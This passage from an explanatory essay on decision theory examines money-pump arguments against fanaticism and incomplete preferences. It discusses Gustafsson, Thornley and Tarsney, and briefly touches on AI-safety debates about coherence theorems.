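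She might also care about having kept to her plan, so that $2,400 after a change of plan is a worse outcome for her than $2,400 without one. It can be reasonable to care about what might have happened. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly, and when Abigail wins she does not want to toss again, although Benjamin no longer has a chance. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and a treat that Abigail won fairly is a different outcome from one she got through favouritism. But once the official has made his announcement, the plan to keep the claim is only a past decision. An agent who tosses a coin between two moral theories would also have trouble using the mother's defence, because it is doubtful that anyone can be unfair to a theory.

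These replies are convincing against someone who keeps to a plan only because she made it, but less so against McClennen's compromise, since an agent who can carry it out ends up $5 richer on every ticket than one who cannot.

### When nobody comes to trade

Rabinowicz argues that all the standard pumps exploit people who make their decisions one at a time. If the owner of the claim could choose among her three plans at the start, and her choice were binding, she would never pay. Foresight alone does not protect her, since she already foresees everything that will happen. He concludes that money pumps support only the conditional advice that an agent should satisfy the axioms if she is going to make her decisions one at a time. Most people will have to, because it is hard to plan all future choices together and people have limited control over what they will choose far in the future.

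If the point of the axioms is to avoid losses, it matters how often people face such a series of offers. Hardly anyone does, and Gustafsson cites evidence that people don't let others money-pump them repeatedly. But he treats the money pump as a sign that something is wrong with a person's preferences, even if no one ever exploits them. He thinks people who change their preferences to escape the pump have drawn the right conclusion from the argument.

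A money pump can also work without a trader. A foundation that ignores small probabilities might prefer a safe project now but know that it would switch to a long shot if a pilot study went well. It could then pay a lawyer to make the safe grant irrevocable. But in most cases an agent could live her whole life without losing any money, and Gustafsson would still call her preferences irrational because of what she would do in a situation she never faces. This conclusion depends entirely on Non-Domination, which critics can reject without making any mistake about money.

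Some critics think that money pumps prove too much. Suppose an agent receives an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to what she has received so far, but she must return all the money and pay a fine if she never refuses one. Each offer looks worth accepting, yet she loses money if she accepts them all, and wanting more dollars is surely not irrational. Gustafsson answers that an agent who was going to accept every later offer should refuse the first one, so rationality cannot require her to accept them all. This answer does not help the fanatic, because the two-coin pump has only two stages of choice and her foresight leads her into it.

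### Theorems and premises

Some writers on AI safety claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, finds that none of the results they cite proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated plans. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker sells someone a set of bets that is certain to lose overall, restrict that person's beliefs but not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated plans, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, has since offered a theorem for a setting in which each action fully determines what happens next, but disputes about long shots arise only when actions leave the outcome uncertain.

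Thornley is right that money-pump arguments need substantive premises, but this is not a strong objection to them. Anyone can state the premises openly and derive a theorem from them, as Tarsney does in his case against fanaticism, although it remains an open question whether the premises are true.

More specifically, he objects that the money pump against incomplete preferences fails, and that the arguments for the other axioms fail with it because they assume Completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, for Continuity and for the stronger form of Independence do assume it. But his pump against cyclic preferences does not, and neither does the one that the official's offer illustrates. So being allowed to leave some comparisons open is not enough to protect an agent from exploitation if she ignores small probabilities or follows the median of several moral theories.

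### Leaving a comparison open

Thornley's example of such a comparison is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap rather than indifference. A gap means that she has compared the options and reached no ranking. An agent who has never thought about a particular choice can still have complete preferences. Gustafsson compares an agent with complete preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having stored every sum.

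Gaps in an agent's preferences seem natural when one option is a long shot. An agent might compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V people, and prefer neither. It might still prefer neither if the certain option saved 1,001 people.

In the standard pump against her, she first chooses between saving 1,001 people for certain and moving on. If she moves on, she can either take the gamble or save 1,000 people for certain. She has no preference between saving the 1,001 and the gamble, so she might move on. She also has no preference between the gamble and saving the 1,000, so she might then save the 1,000. If she does both, she has let one more person die for no gain.

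But her preferences do not force her to do this. At the second choice she could equally well take the gamble, which she does not think is worse than saving 1,001 people. The owner of the claim, by contrast, had to pay the official if she followed her preferences with foresight.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the possibility of a loss. An agent who follows it never chooses an option if she earlier turned down something she prefers to it. Once she has turned down saving 1,001 people, she cannot choose to save 1,000, so she takes the gamble. If she can foresee the offers, the policy does not make her act against a preference here. Suppose she preferred saving 1,000 people to the gamble. By transitivity, she would also prefer saving 1,001 to the gamble, and so would prefer it to everything she could get by turning it down. She would therefore not have turned it down.

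Gustafsson argues that the agent should not move on. Moving on and then saving only 1,000 people is irrational, so one of those two choices must be irrational. He does not think it can be the choice to save 1,000, because by then she can no longer save 1,001 and she does not prefer the gamble. It must therefore be the choice to move on. Since he holds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent later does, moving on is irrational even if she would then take the gamble.

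He concludes that she must not pass up an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and could not get her anything she prefers. This precaution protects her in the two-choice case but leads her into a loss in a longer one, where she again has no preference between any of the sure rescues and either gamble.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Saves 1,001 people for certain | Gets the second offer |
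| Second | Saves 1,000 people for certain | Gets the third offer |
| Third | A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V people | Gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V − 1 people | Saves 1,002 people for certain |

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third might therefore leave her with the gamble on V − 1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the gamble on V, so she follows the precaution and accepts. Since she would accept the third offer, her choice at the second is in effect between saving 1,000 people and the gamble on V, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with 1,000 people saved, and could not get her anything she prefers to saving 1,001, so she accepts it, although she could have saved 1,002 people by refusing every offer.

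Thornley's policy would prevent this, because an agent who followed it would never settle for saving 1,000 people after refusing to save 1,001. Gustafsson objects that breaking the policy would not be irrational once the chance to save 1,001 has gone, because the option the agent turned down is then a sunk cost.

This objection is weaker than it was against the owner of the claim. The owner had to act against a preference to keep to her plan, whereas an agent with gaps in her preferences only has to let her earlier choices settle what those preferences leave open. The precaution is also hard to accept because it forbids the agent to move on even if she is certain that she will take the gamble, which she does not consider worse than saving the 1,001.

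### Two rules against dominated plans

Tarsney reaches a similar result by treating preferences as a kind of intention. On his account, an agent prefers one prospect to another if she intends not to choose the other at any last choice where both are available. She can have such intentions about cases she has never considered, just as an official who has resolved never to take bribes intends to refuse one that nobody has offered. An agent with cyclic preferences then contradicts herself even if no trader exists. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has to choose among all three, she intends not to choose any of them.

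He proposes two rules for intentions:

- Avoidance of Dominated Actions: if every plan that reaches a later choice and takes a certain option there is stochastically dominated, the agent must rule out taking that option there. She can do this by never reaching the choice or by intending to refuse the option if she does.
- Avoidance of Dominated Strategies: her intentions as a whole must not be such that every way of filling in their details is stochastically dominated.

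The rule against dominated actions blocks the two-choice pump. Only one plan ends with saving 1,000 people, and saving 1,001 at the start dominates it. So from the start she must intend either to save the 1,001 or to move on and take the gamble. She does not need a preference between those two plans. But once she has moved on, she intends to choose the gamble over saving 1,000. On Tarsney's account, this means her own choice has filled the gap in her preferences, and she now prefers the gamble.

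The agent is safe from exploitation only while her intentions stay the same, and Tarsney does not think it irrational to change them. Complete preferences would not protect her if she changed her mind either. Tarsney conjectures that the rule against dominated actions blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences, but he has no proof. Thornley claims that his own policy makes an agent immune to all of them.

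The rule against dominated strategies is necessary for the two-coin pump. Even an agent who starts with the better of the two blue games might swap its result for the green game. No single swap is a dominated action, but swapping after every possible result is a dominated strategy. She must therefore remain open to keeping some results, so she cannot intend to maximise expected value in every case.

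Neither rule helps the owner of the claim as much as it helps an agent with gaps in its preferences. The rule against dominated actions forbids her to pay the official $5, so she can obey it only by going against her preferences and her foresight, which still favour paying. An agent who leaves the right comparisons open does not face this conflict.

### What the rules allow

Tarsney calls the resulting position constrained permissivism. An agent may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that always rises with value. She may also have gaps in her preferences that make her neither a fanatic nor an opponent of fanaticism. She is not permitted to be a fanatic, because of the two-coin pump, or to satisfy general anti-fanaticism, because of the cycle theorem.

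She can still behave much like a fanatic. Her utility could be proportional to the number of lives saved up to the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 and level off only beyond it. Or she could intend to maximise expected value until she faces something like the two-coin pump. A bounded utility function would commit her in advance to a stopping point, which gaps let her leave open.

A rational agent can get closer to expected value than to general anti-fanaticism. She can rank any finite list of prospects exactly as expected value does without breaking the rules. But every general anti-fanatic either has cyclic preferences among some finite set of prospects or fails to prefer the better of two sure outcomes, and no rational agent can have such preferences. At most, she can leave open which swap in the cycle she will refuse.

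Permissivism has drawbacks for people on both sides. Tarsney has to reject Anteriority, which many people find compelling, and allow that someone might rationally give up a guaranteed, very good future for a tiny chance of an astronomically better one.

Another objection is that Tarsney's view gives too little guidance. If an agent must choose between saving 1,000 people and taking the one-in-a-trillion gamble, the rules may permit either. Tarsney replies that in practice she usually has much less freedom, because uncertainty about distant lives often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. This helps with many real choices, but not with gambles whose probability is below the threshold set by her uncertainty, which include the most extreme long shots.

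For these gambles, the rules restrict how her choices fit together over time but do not tell her how to make the first one. If two agents with the same values and evidence each had to choose between the gamble and saving 1,000 people, the rules could allow the first to save the 1,000 but forbid the second to, only because the second once turned down a chance to save 1,001. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to return to Completeness and settle how an agent will trade lives against probabilities before she faces any gamble.
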